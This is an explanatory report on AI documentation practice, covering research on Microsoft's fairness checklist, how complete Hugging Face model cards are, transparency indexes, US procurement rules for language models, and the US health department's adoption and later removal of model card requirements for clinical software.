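The checklist leaves the choice of fairness criteria to the team, and later research by the group suggests that this choice can be hard. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) examined how teams plan disaggregated evaluations, which report results separately for each group of people. The study involved 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies.

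The researchers first interviewed a manager from each team. Seven of the teams then attended two 90-minute workshops, where they chose metrics, groups and data for a test of their own product. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning in between, but none did.

Most teams had no standard metric to use. One team usually judged its text suggestions by how often people accepted them, but a difference in acceptance between two groups would not necessarily reveal a harm. Another team built a fraud detector. Fraud specialists wanted a strict model, but the business side did not want to flag almost every client, and one team member said the disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team eventually gave in to the business side. The discussions had not included the people whose payments the model might wrongly label as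 fraud.

Privacy rules also limited what teams could collect about users' age, race or gender, so several teams considered asking colleagues to volunteer these details. This would be quicker than recruiting outsiders, but one participant said the data would come from "people who type like us, talk like us".

The teams identified more groups than they could test, so they had to decide which came first. Some suggested starting with problems that were easy to fix, such as poor performance for speakers of British English, although AI systems rarely perform especially badly for those speakers. Others considered which failures might go viral or which markets mattered most to the business. One manager worried that speakers of lower-priority languages might receive a useful feature two years late and fall further behind.

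A team could record any of these reasons and still follow the fairness checklist, which calls for openness about priorities but does not rank them. Participants wanted their companies to supply a common list of groups to consider and help them collect data. Many participants worked on language products, and teams in other fields may face a different mix of problems. A company-wide list would still make it harder for any team to leave out a group without explaining why.

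### Adapting the checklist to a product

The checklist's designers told teams to adapt it but did not explain who should do this or how. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (2024), Madaio, Chen and colleagues studied this adaptation with 13 practitioners from seven organisations. In interviews of about an hour, participants edited the checklist for their own kind of product while thinking aloud, and sketched how the process would work in their team. Three had already used the checklist at work.

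Adapting the checklist took substantial work. One healthcare participant described adding US rules on patient data to a general checklist. Others wanted to skip stages or regroup the items by theme. One preferred to add fairness questions to the existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. That would probably help a team adopt the checklist, but Madaio and colleagues warn that fairness might then become a minor part of privacy.

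Someone also had to turn each checklist item into a task. One participant loved the item about who gains and loses power through a system, but expected colleagues to ask what they could do about it. Ojewale and colleagues had heard similar complaints from auditors about vague guidance.

Changing a template can also remove important sections. Madaio and colleagues cite a team that reused its version of a dataset template for a second dataset it believed to be similar. That version lacked sections that proved highly relevant to the second dataset.

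Going through the items together also made colleagues more aware of possible harms and gave them a shared vocabulary. One participant's team could refer back to an early discussion when someone later asked why a model included race or gender. The team needed that data to measure whether the effects differed between groups.

Participants were less sure who should be in charge. They mostly expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but did not know who should decide whether an item was complete or who could stop a release if the results were bad. One participant wanted a trained adviser to read the team's answers and point out what it had missed. Another feared that people would treat the checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it on every project, and thought it useful only to people who took part in good faith.

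An outside reviewer seems worth the risk, though both participants had a point. Without outside review, a team faces no consequences for a vague answer. Simons and Broniatowski tested the AI RMF with a simulation of bank staff, and their results suggested a related weakness, because the employees closest to a problem often lacked the authority to fix it.

Some items have become harder to use because the checklist assumes that a team defines its datasets and then builds a model, whereas many teams now start with a large model from another company. They may know little about its training data and be unable to change it. Such a team can still test its own product with the people it will affect, but it would have to rewrite the items on datasets or pass them to the model's supplier.

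The sample was small, and most participants worked for large technology companies, so the study cannot show how common these difficulties are. The researchers relied on what participants remembered or imagined. They recommend watching teams adapt a checklist over time, which would give a better idea of how much work the adaptation takes.

### What Microsoft uses now

Microsoft's internal rules included a different template, for impact assessments. The *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022) required teams to complete an impact assessment for every AI system early in development and go over it with designated reviewers. The *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) covers a system's possible effects on people, organisations and society, and includes a table where teams list the benefits and harms for each stakeholder group.

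*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) reports that the template Microsoft made compulsory came out of discussions with people inside the company, and that organisations rarely publish evaluations of such templates. The fairness checklist's design process is therefore better documented than the compulsory template's, but good evidence of results is scarce for both kinds of document.

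Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. Some requirements now apply to every system and others only to particular situations (Microsoft, *Responsible AI in 2026*, 2026). Employees answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software directs them to the requirements that fit its risks (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, 2026). From July 2025 to June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for expert guidance. A separate programme handled more than 450 cases of sensitive use, such as systems that prioritise access to healthcare. These arrangements provide the kind of reviewer that one participant in the 2024 study wanted, although the reviewers still work for Microsoft.

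Microsoft's *RAI Assessment Template* (RAI stands for "responsible AI"), published on GitHub, may also help with vague items. One of its purposes is to produce entries for a team's backlog, its list of remaining work. An entry such as "test the form with a screen reader" is easier to assign and check than an instruction to consider who might suffer harm.

The fairness checklist has become less prominent. Microsoft's *Empowering responsible AI practices*, an older web page, featured it as one of three tools. A later, similar page had a link to a blog post in its place. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Tools and practices* listed the impact assessment template and Fairlearn, a software package for assessing fairness, but not the checklist. Microsoft's research site dates the last change to the checklist's project page to 6 February 2022. Microsoft has probably stopped maintaining the checklist,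 so teams that adopt it would probably have to update it themselves.

### The comparison with surgical checklists

Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* project page credits checklists in aviation, medicine and structural engineering with "well-documented success in saving lives and improving professional practices". That claim is too strong for structural engineering. Madaio and colleagues (2020) found little research on whether checklists work in that field, and most of it used simulations. The project page also warns that people may misuse or ignore a checklist that does not meet their needs.

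Medicine has better evidence, but it is mixed. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported fewer deaths and complications after hospitals introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. A 2014 study in the Canadian province of Ontario found no significant change after surgical checklists became compulsory. The Ontario study may have missed a small benefit, but its result makes it harder to assume that requiring a checklist will reproduce the earlier success.

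One possible explanation is that a rule can make a hospital adopt a form without making the surgical team stop and talk. Other research that Madaio and colleagues reviewed fits this idea. Some surgeons at first refused to use checklists. Hospitals had more success when staff helped design and introduce the checklist and when its tasks matched people's roles. A well-introduced checklist could also make nurses feel more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen.

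Familiar checklists can fail, as they have in aviation. After several airline crashes in the 1980s involving misused checklists, researchers studied how crews used them. Manufacturers had often written the checklists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant and so missed critical actions. The researchers recommended adapting checklists to each airline and having one pilot read each item aloud while the other confirmed it.

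The fairness checklist meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition for success | How far the fairness checklist meets it |
|---|---|
| Users help to design it | Well: 48 practitioners contributed |
| It fits existing work | Partly: it suggests suitable meetings, but teams must adapt the items |
| Each task has an owner | Poorly: the team has to assign every item |
| A second person confirms each item | Poorly: it includes no such step |
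| Staff can raise concerns and managers listen | Uncertain: this depends on the employer |

A company could improve the last three by naming an owner and a reviewer for each item and letting the reviewer delay a release, but other differences from surgery would remain. A nurse can confirm within seconds that the right patient is on the table, but it is harder to confirm that a team has thought hard enough about stereotypes. Hospitals also count deaths and complications, so researchers can compare results before and after they adopt a checklist. An unfair hiring system may reject people for years without them knowing why, and few of the teams in the 2020 study monitored fairness after launch.

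Madaio and colleagues considered structural engineering a closer match, because engineers use checklists to make sure the right people have met to discuss risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. That is a sensible model for a fairness checklist, but there is little evidence that it works because of the lack of research in engineering. A more convincing test would be to give the fairness checklist to some development teams and not to others, then compare the harms each group found before launch with those users reported afterwards.

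## How many organisations use the templates, and how fully

A company that has "adopted" model cards may only have published a document with that title. It may also have filled the document with specific information about its model, and its staff or customers may have used that information to make a decision, such as rejecting a model that works badly for some of the people it would affect.

Researchers can count millions of model cards because developers publish them, but they know less about what the cards contain and very little about whether anyone acts on them. Counting the organisations that use the AI RMF or the fairness checklist is difficult, because they normally don't publish their records.

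### How many models have a card

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face when the data was collected. About 67% had a model card. The median card had about 238 words, enough for about 26 words in each of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. Cards ranged from 11 characters to about 2.8 million words.

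Many models on the site are altered versions of other models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants, including versions trained further for a particular task and compressed versions that need less computing power. Laufer and colleagues traced these family trees and found that cards tended to get shorter from parent to descendant and to contain more template text and automatically generated text. Someone who downloads a descendant may have to rely on the original card, which describes the model before it was changed.

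In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 (99.6%) of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026.

The two studies cover very different sets of models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that only about 3% of the 2.9 million models in a snapshot of the site had more than 100 downloads. A hospital choosing a well-known model can therefore expect to find a card, but someone browsing the whole site will often find none.

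### What the cards contain

Chae and colleagues also checked what the cards for their 500 models included.

| What the researchers found | Models | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related content | 376 | 75.2% |
| A term about harmful bias or uniform output | 183 | 36.6% |
| An acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses | 106 | 21.2% |

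The researchers identified "safety-related content" by searching for keywords drawn from the twelve risks in NIST's profile for generative AI, so a card could qualify by warning of a danger without reporting a test. They found that safety sections often contained broad disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Terms about information security were the most common, appearing on 288 cards. Little more than a third of the cards used a term from the bias category, although bias was the problem that led Google's researchers to propose model cards.

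The count of use policies is stricter. Alibaba has published a policy for its Qwen models, but the researchers did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500, so counting the policy would have raised the figure from 21% to about 40%. The lower figure better reflects what a reader can learn from the card.

Erfan and colleagues measured completeness field by field for the 97,940 models in their snapshot with more than 100 downloads. They used a program that compiles an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, licence, datasets and documentation. The program found everything it needed to identify each model, but on average it could fill only 19.5% of the fields for model-card information. It found datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%.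 Nearly every inventory had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text.

Some of the gaps probably arise because the program missed information that the cards contain. It found no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, whereas Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), who read ten cards themselves for *Model Cards Revisited*, found intended uses in almost all of them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The model-card fields also include technical settings such as vocabulary size, which the program found for 59% of models. The average of 19.5% is therefore a rough measure of what software can retrieve, and a careful reader might learn more from the same cards.

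The 99.6% figure is the share of models that have a card, while 19.5% is the average share of fields filled in, so these percentages don't show a steady fall in one measure. If every model had a card that was one-fifth full, the first measure would be 100% and the second 20%. The first figure also comes from a sample of 500 very popular models, and the second from nearly 98,000 that had passed a low threshold.

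Comparisons within a single study are safer, and they still show a large drop from having a card to filling it in. Among the 500 popular models, nearly all had a card, three-quarters had some safety-related content and just over a third used a term about bias. None of the 97,940 inventories had more than half of the model-card fields filled. The program found technical limitations for 49% of models with a linked research paper and a named dataset, against 7% of models with neither. People who have already written a paper may find it easier to describe a model's limits.

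### The same information under 97 names

Software misses information partly because authors use so many different headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information about using a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, and licences under eight. A program that looks for one heading may miss the same subject under another, though a person would usually recognise it.

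The researchers also rated how well the 100 cards covered 11 subjects. More than 90% mentioned the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, though often superficially. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, which is how well people can understand what happens inside the model.

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies, including Liang and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 32,000 model cards, also found large variation in sections such as intended use, evaluation and limitations.

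Puhlfürß and colleagues checked model cards against a more demanding standard. They compiled 43 requirements for what a model's documentation should explain, using sources that included 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation templates. They chose five cards at random from those that earlier researchers had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards met 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards met 11. None of the ten explained how users could understand the reasons for a model's predictions.

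Ten cards are too few to represent the whole site, but the choice of cards should have favoured good documentation. The 43-item standard also explains some of the gaps. Google's original template calls for only 20 of the items, so a developer could complete every section and still miss more than half. Some of the other items, such as a procedure for handling liability claims, suit a company selling a product better than a student sharing an experiment.

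### Origins that a card may leave out

Model cards often omit where a model's behaviour came from. Laufer and colleagues' family trees of models rely on developers naming the models they adapted. But a model can also learn from one it wasn't adapted from, for example if a developer trains it on the other model's answers or uses the other model to judge its answers during training.

Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way, and call the result a hidden heritage problem. Users cannot tell whether a model's safety behaviour, refusal style or moral outlook came from someone else's system.

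Suppose a charity builds a health advice service on a small open-weight model whose developer trained it on a larger model's answers. Researchers later discover that the larger model's answers often understate the side effects of a drug. The charity's service may have the same fault, but if the model card does not name the larger model, the charity has no reason to check. Undisclosed training material can also distort test results, because the larger model's answers may include questions from the benchmarks the developer uses to test the small model.

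Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for open-weight models that would name the models and synthetic data that shaped a new model, explain how its developer trained it to behave safely, and report the conditions in which that training fails. Such a card would help the charity more than another general warning about harmful output. It would also require developers to admit how much they had learned from competitors, which some would be reluctant to do.

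### Two ways to score a company

Some researchers score the developers instead of counting cards, and the results depend heavily on what they look for. To score 50 models, Mamirov and colleagues built a program that searches for public information on each subject in their framework. Three language models then label the information as detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority decides. The whole exercise cost less than $3. (The paper gives the number of subjects as 23, although its own table lists 36.)

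Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) relied more on people for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an index that scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. They asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. For six of the 13 companies, including xAI and Anthropic, they gathered the information themselves, with some help from AI agents.

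| | Transparency Atlas | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| What it scores | 50 models, grouped by provider | 13 companies |
| Who decides | Three language models, by majority vote | Researchers, after consulting the companies |
| Emphasis | Safety tests and severe risks, worth 45% of the score | Training data, computing power, the model, its use and its effects |
| xAI | About 80% | 14 |
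| Anthropic | About 80% | In a middle group that averages 36 |

xAI is therefore among the most open developers by one measure and shares last place by the other. Its card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which earn many points in the Atlas. The Index has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as its data and computing power, and others on how people use it. Both scores may be fair, but somebody who wants to know where xAI got its training data would learn little from the 80%.

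The Atlas emphasises safety, and it found large gaps in safety documentation. Each model could earn up to four points for documentation of deceptive behaviour, or 200 points across all 50 models. The models lost 148 of those points, as well as 124 of 200 for hallucinations and 116 of 200 for child safety tests.

The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Part of this fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers tightened the criteria for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time. Two of those companies, xAI and Midjourney, came last with 14 points each.

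Six companies already in the Index lost points, from two at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. The addition of new companies cannot explain these losses, though the harder indicators might. The clearest sign of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in the Index's history.

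Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually publish test results but often leave out details that outsiders need to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot rule out that a model scored well by remembering questions it had already seen.

### The AI RMF and the fairness checklist

Copies of a wiki page state that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies use the AI RMF, and credit the figure to the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne's *What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework?* does not include that figure or mention a survey. It calls the framework "the most widely adopted AI governance standard in the US" but gives no evidence.

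The same page is unreliable on other points. It describes four "Implementation Tiers", which belong to NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, and it calls the generative AI profile "forthcoming" although NIST released it in July 2024. The 40–60% figure may have another origin, but it can't be treated as an estimate until someone finds a survey behind it.

Surveys with a known sample have asked broader questions. AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) reports a survey of more than 400 people in governance, risk and compliance. 82% said they were using AI across their organisation's functions, but only 25% reported a fully implemented programme for governing it. In McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, organisations averaged 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) asked 1,000 organisations in 20 industries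 and 19 regions about their governance, risk management and measures against risks such as discrimination.

None of these results measures how many companies use the AI RMF. A company may have a complete governance programme that follows another standard, or it may apply NIST's framework to one system and have no wider programme. The true rate could therefore be above or below AuditBoard's 25%. The survey also reached only people who work in governance or compliance, and companies that employ such people probably do more of this work than others.

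Organisations can use as little of the NIST framework as they like, so asking them only whether they use it would reveal little. Survey questions about which subcategories a company applied to its latest system, and whether the work changed anything about the release, would be more useful.

There is even less evidence on use of the fairness checklist. In the 2024 study by Madaio and colleagues of how people adapt it, three of the 13 participants had already used it at work. The researchers had recruited participants to discuss the checklist, so this proportion is not an estimate of how many teams use it. None of the group's studies was designed to measure that.

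According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time. Even if researchers knew how many teams used Microsoft's fairness checklist, they would therefore struggle to link its use to fairer systems.

### Whether anyone acts on a card

A model card can inform a decision only if it is published in time, and in 2025 Google and xAI each released a model weeks before publishing its card. Users may also ignore a card that is published on time. The best way to find out whether cards affect decisions would be to watch buyers choose between models with and without good documentation. Most of the available evidence is less direct, such as whether models with better cards have more users.

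Wu and colleagues studied 66,909 Hugging Face models in February 2026, leaving out recent uploads, small files and models with fewer than two "likes". They compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer cards (a median of 451 words, against 234), with more code examples and links to papers and source code.

Longer cards may attract users, but Wu and colleagues state that their results do not establish this. A famous company may have many users because of its name and also have staff to write its documentation. The difference in card length is also small by the usual statistical standard, so many unpopular models have longer cards than popular ones.

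Chae and colleagues found no similar pattern among their 500 models. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many such terms, while those for Qwen models contained few.

The two results are compatible because one study compared popular models with obscure ones, while the other compared only popular models. They also measured different things, and a card can grow longer without covering more risks. When Wu and colleagues read 18 popular cards themselves, 17 had a code example, but only 12 had anything on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. People who download a model may care more about getting it to run than about these topics.

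In *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) classified 662 discussions from the Hugging Face pages of 38 language and multimodal models. Users raised access and licensing in 137 discussions, and problems with running or deploying a model in 121. They raised documentation in 72, mainly the quality of instructions and example code. Bias and content moderation came up in four.

The figure of four out of 662 understates how many people care about bias, because these forums attract developers who need help. A company that rejected a model because of its card would have little reason to post there, and a job applicant rejected by a biased model would probably not know which model the employer used. The discussions are still good evidence that the people who ask developers for better documentation mostly want better instructions.

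People can also do the work a template calls for without making a better decision, as happened in more than half of the responses in the simulated test of the AI RMF.

### Cost, secrecy and weak demand

Mamirov and colleagues suggest several reasons for thin documentation. Writing full documentation takes staff time, and a company in a hurry may put the product first. The necessary facts are scattered among engineers, safety teams and communications staff. Developers face several competing templates with no agreed standard, and detailed disclosure may help their rivals. Few people can check whether a card is complete, so a developer faces few consequences for publishing an incomplete one.

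The time and money needed to write a model card are a good explanation for why a third of Hugging Face models have none, since many authors share a model without expecting anyone to rely on it. Testing enough people in every subgroup can also be expensive. This explanation is less convincing for large companies. The top group in the Index, which averaged 78 points, included IBM as well as AI21 Labs and Writer, which are far smaller than Google or Meta. Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

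What companies leave out is consistent with a wish to protect secrets. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. Rivals could learn from details of the training data and computing power. Lawyers may also advise silence about training data because copyright owners could use the information in court. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its training data. But many cards also omit unsuitable uses and known weaknesses, which would reveal few secrets. IBM's score of 95 also suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although a developer competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose.

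Weak demand explains more of the pattern. If few users choose a model for its account of bias or limitations, a developer gains little by writing one. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on selling to businesses were considerably more open than those focused on consumers, and business customers are more likely to ask detailed questions before they buy. The researchers also think the largest developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have no strong reason to aim for a high one.

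The 2024 edition of the Index gives the best evidence that companies disclose more when asked. For the first time, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators, including the computing power behind their models and how they enforce their usage policies. They could have published most of this earlier, so neither cost nor secrecy had made disclosure impossible. Scores later fell, perhaps partly because the effect does not last unless somebody keeps asking.

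## Laws and purchasing rules that call for the templates

Companies gave the Foundation Model Transparency Index more information when its researchers asked for it, but researchers cannot force companies to answer. Large customers can require a model card in their contracts, and legislatures can require disclosure by law. A legislature can also create a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it followed a named framework such as the AI RMF.

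Rules that call for these templates can disappear quickly. In 2026 the US government decided to drop its model card requirement for health software, and Colorado replaced a law that had offered a safe harbour to companies following the AI RMF.

### When the US government buys a language model

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers large language models. It puts into practice an executive order under which the models that agencies buy must be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must request four things from a seller:

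- the acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- model, system or data cards
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

The same applies when a language model is part of a larger software product. OMB describes what the cards often contain, such as a summary of the training process, known risks and benchmark scores, but does not prescribe headings. It also notes that few sellers produce all three kinds of card. A seller could probably satisfy the request with a card it has already published.

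Where possible, agencies should avoid making sellers disclose sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights. Agencies can still ask for more than the minimum if the planned use requires it, as a public chatbot might. An agency could request the results of the seller's bias tests, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, or a list of any training done outside the United States.

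These extra requests should relate directly to truthfulness and neutrality. OMB suggests testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics, and says that some agencies will need to compare results across languages. It does not ask for error rates by age, race or disability, so an agency that wants the subgroup results central to Google's original proposal would need another reason to request them. The memo does not mention the AI RMF either, although Dhiman reports that the framework is increasingly an expected baseline in US procurement.

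Agencies often buy through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model. OMB accepts that the available information will then depend on whether the developer cooperates. It also says agencies should state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they exercise an option to extend.

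The memo does not cover national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it to them. Agencies do not have to apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but should still check those models before using them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

This kind of purchasing rule makes it harder for a developer to sell a model without a card, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-4.1 in 2025. It does less to improve a poor card, because each agency decides whether the information is enough.

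### The model card requirement in health software

The US health department went further and specified what developers had to disclose. Its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for software that holds patients' records. Developers have a strong commercial reason to take part, because doctors and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified products.

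In January 2024 ONC published the HTI-1 rule, which added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions". C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the definition, which covers technology that learns relationships from training data and produces an output, such as a prediction or recommendation, to support a decision. A sepsis alert would meet it, as would a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon after discharge.

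From January 2025, certified software that included such a tool had to offer users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC called source attributes. The table groups some of them, using a fact sheet from HIMSS, a health technology association (*HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024), and a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the rule's removal (*Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026).

| Information about the tool | Question it could help a hospital answer |
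|---|---|
| Developer and source of funding | Who built it, and who paid? |
| Output, intended use and uses outside its scope | What does the score predict, and for which patients? |
| Use of demographic, social and health-status data | Does the tool take account of race, age or living conditions? |
| Training and test data | Did the developer use data from patients like ours? |
| Validation and performance | How well did it work, and where? |
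| Known risks and limits | When should staff distrust it? |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Who will notice if it gets worse? |

Developers had to write the information in plain language and either show it on the screen or link to it. They also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied and review the information regularly. The resulting disclosure was close to a model card, and ONC used that name for the requirements.

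### Why ONC decided to remove it

ONC proposed removing the requirement on 29 December 2025 and finalised the removal on 26 October 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. The rule cuts 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It keeps the criterion on decision support but drops its requirements for displaying source attributes, keeping them up to date and managing risk (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

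ASTP/ONC, as the office then called itself, explained its reasoning in the proposal's section on decision support interventions. It relied partly on a January 2025 executive order that called for a review of actions taken under the previous administration's AI policy. The office acknowledged that it had first proposed the transparency requirements more than six months before that policy existed, but it considered the aims of the requirements and the policy similar.

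The office also cited developers' reports that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information while caring for patients. It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed one source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on its own patients. The office concluded that it had wrongly assumed health care organisations would find the information valuable when choosing a tool.

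The office also now believed that hospitals were not realising the benefits it had predicted in HTI-1. It had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone.

Developers of certified software also complained that the rule was unfair, because other technology companies could sell similar health tools without meeting it. The office agreed that it lacked the legal power to treat all such products alike. Finally, it accepted developers' argument that the requirements burdened innovation.

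ONC kept much of this reasoning in the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic, it concluded that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter, reports that ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost.

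The size of that cost is unclear because the department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, and much of it comes from changes unrelated to AI. The estimate is roughly the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, at a 7% discount rate.

### Whether hospitals consulted the information

There is little evidence about use on either side. The office's statement about clinicians cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents developers of electronic health records. The association's members had to pay to comply with the requirement, and the letter was written less than four months after it took effect. The association may still have been right, since a doctor treating a patient with suspected sepsis is unlikely to stop and read about training data.

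The lack of public evidence is also a weak argument, because hospitals do not usually publish which screens their staff open or which products they reject. The office wrote its proposal within a year of the first displays, which was too soon to judge a ten-year forecast. A count of how often people opened the information, or a survey of the hospital committees that approve AI tools, would have been more informative.

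*Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI in health care, supports the requirement and recommends that hospitals demand the source attributes before accepting a clinical AI tool. It reports that several major academic medical centres adopted the model card as a standard format, but gives no figures.

In its comment on the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) described an inquiry it began in August 2022 into racial and ethnic bias in the software hospitals used. Many hospitals relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was fair, and they generally knew little about how the seller had built it. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. The inquiry began more than two years before the source attributes appeared, so it is better evidence that hospitals needed the information than that they used it.

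The department also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. In the coalition's March 2025 survey, about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The coalition has introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, which suggests some demand, although people who value transparency in a survey may still ignore a model card at work.

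### Objections to the removal

A large majority of the public comments on this part of HTI-5 opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers, because a hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams would use a model card before a tool went live, when they had time to read it, and could later compare the tool's performance with the developer's account.

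This is a convincing reply to ONC's argument about busy clinicians. ONC could have dropped the display on clinicians' screens and still required developers to give the same information to each hospital that bought the software. The California Department of Justice similarly urged ONC to revise model cards that people found hard to use instead of abolishing them.

The department also described problems that hospitals can miss. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that used patients' past health costs as a measure of need when selecting them for extra care. Black patients often had less access to care, which lowered their costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card that stated what the tool predicted might have prompted a hospital to ask whether cost was a good substitute for need.

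Hospitals also have a legal reason to want the information, because federal law requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. California argued that this would become much harder without model cards. ONC cited the same non-discrimination rule as a remaining safeguard, even though it removed information that hospitals could have used to comply with that rule. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

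California replied to the complaint about unfairness that certified software is so common that standards for it affect the whole industry. The reply does not remove the disadvantage to certified developers, but hospitals now lose a source of information about the certified tools without gaining one about the others.

The department also cited a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and a health AI company over false statements to hospitals about its products. This evidence is less helpful to the department's case, because a company willing to mislead its customers could also do so in a model card. The card would still give the hospital a written statement to rely on in a dispute.

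ONC responded differently to comments on privacy and security and, according to Gayed, kept all 13 criteria in that area after proposing to remove them. Providers had objected that without the criteria they would have to verify the protections themselves. Small and rural providers were especially worried because they had little power to negotiate contracts. A small hospital has the same difficulty when it wants to know how a seller trained and tested a model.

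The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5 while it continued to study the rule. The model card requirement formally remains in force until its removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, the rule's general effective date according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress.

Developers may continue to provide the information voluntarily, and hospitals can require it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing all 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and asking for them again with each update to the model. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a rural clinic might have to accept the seller's standard terms.

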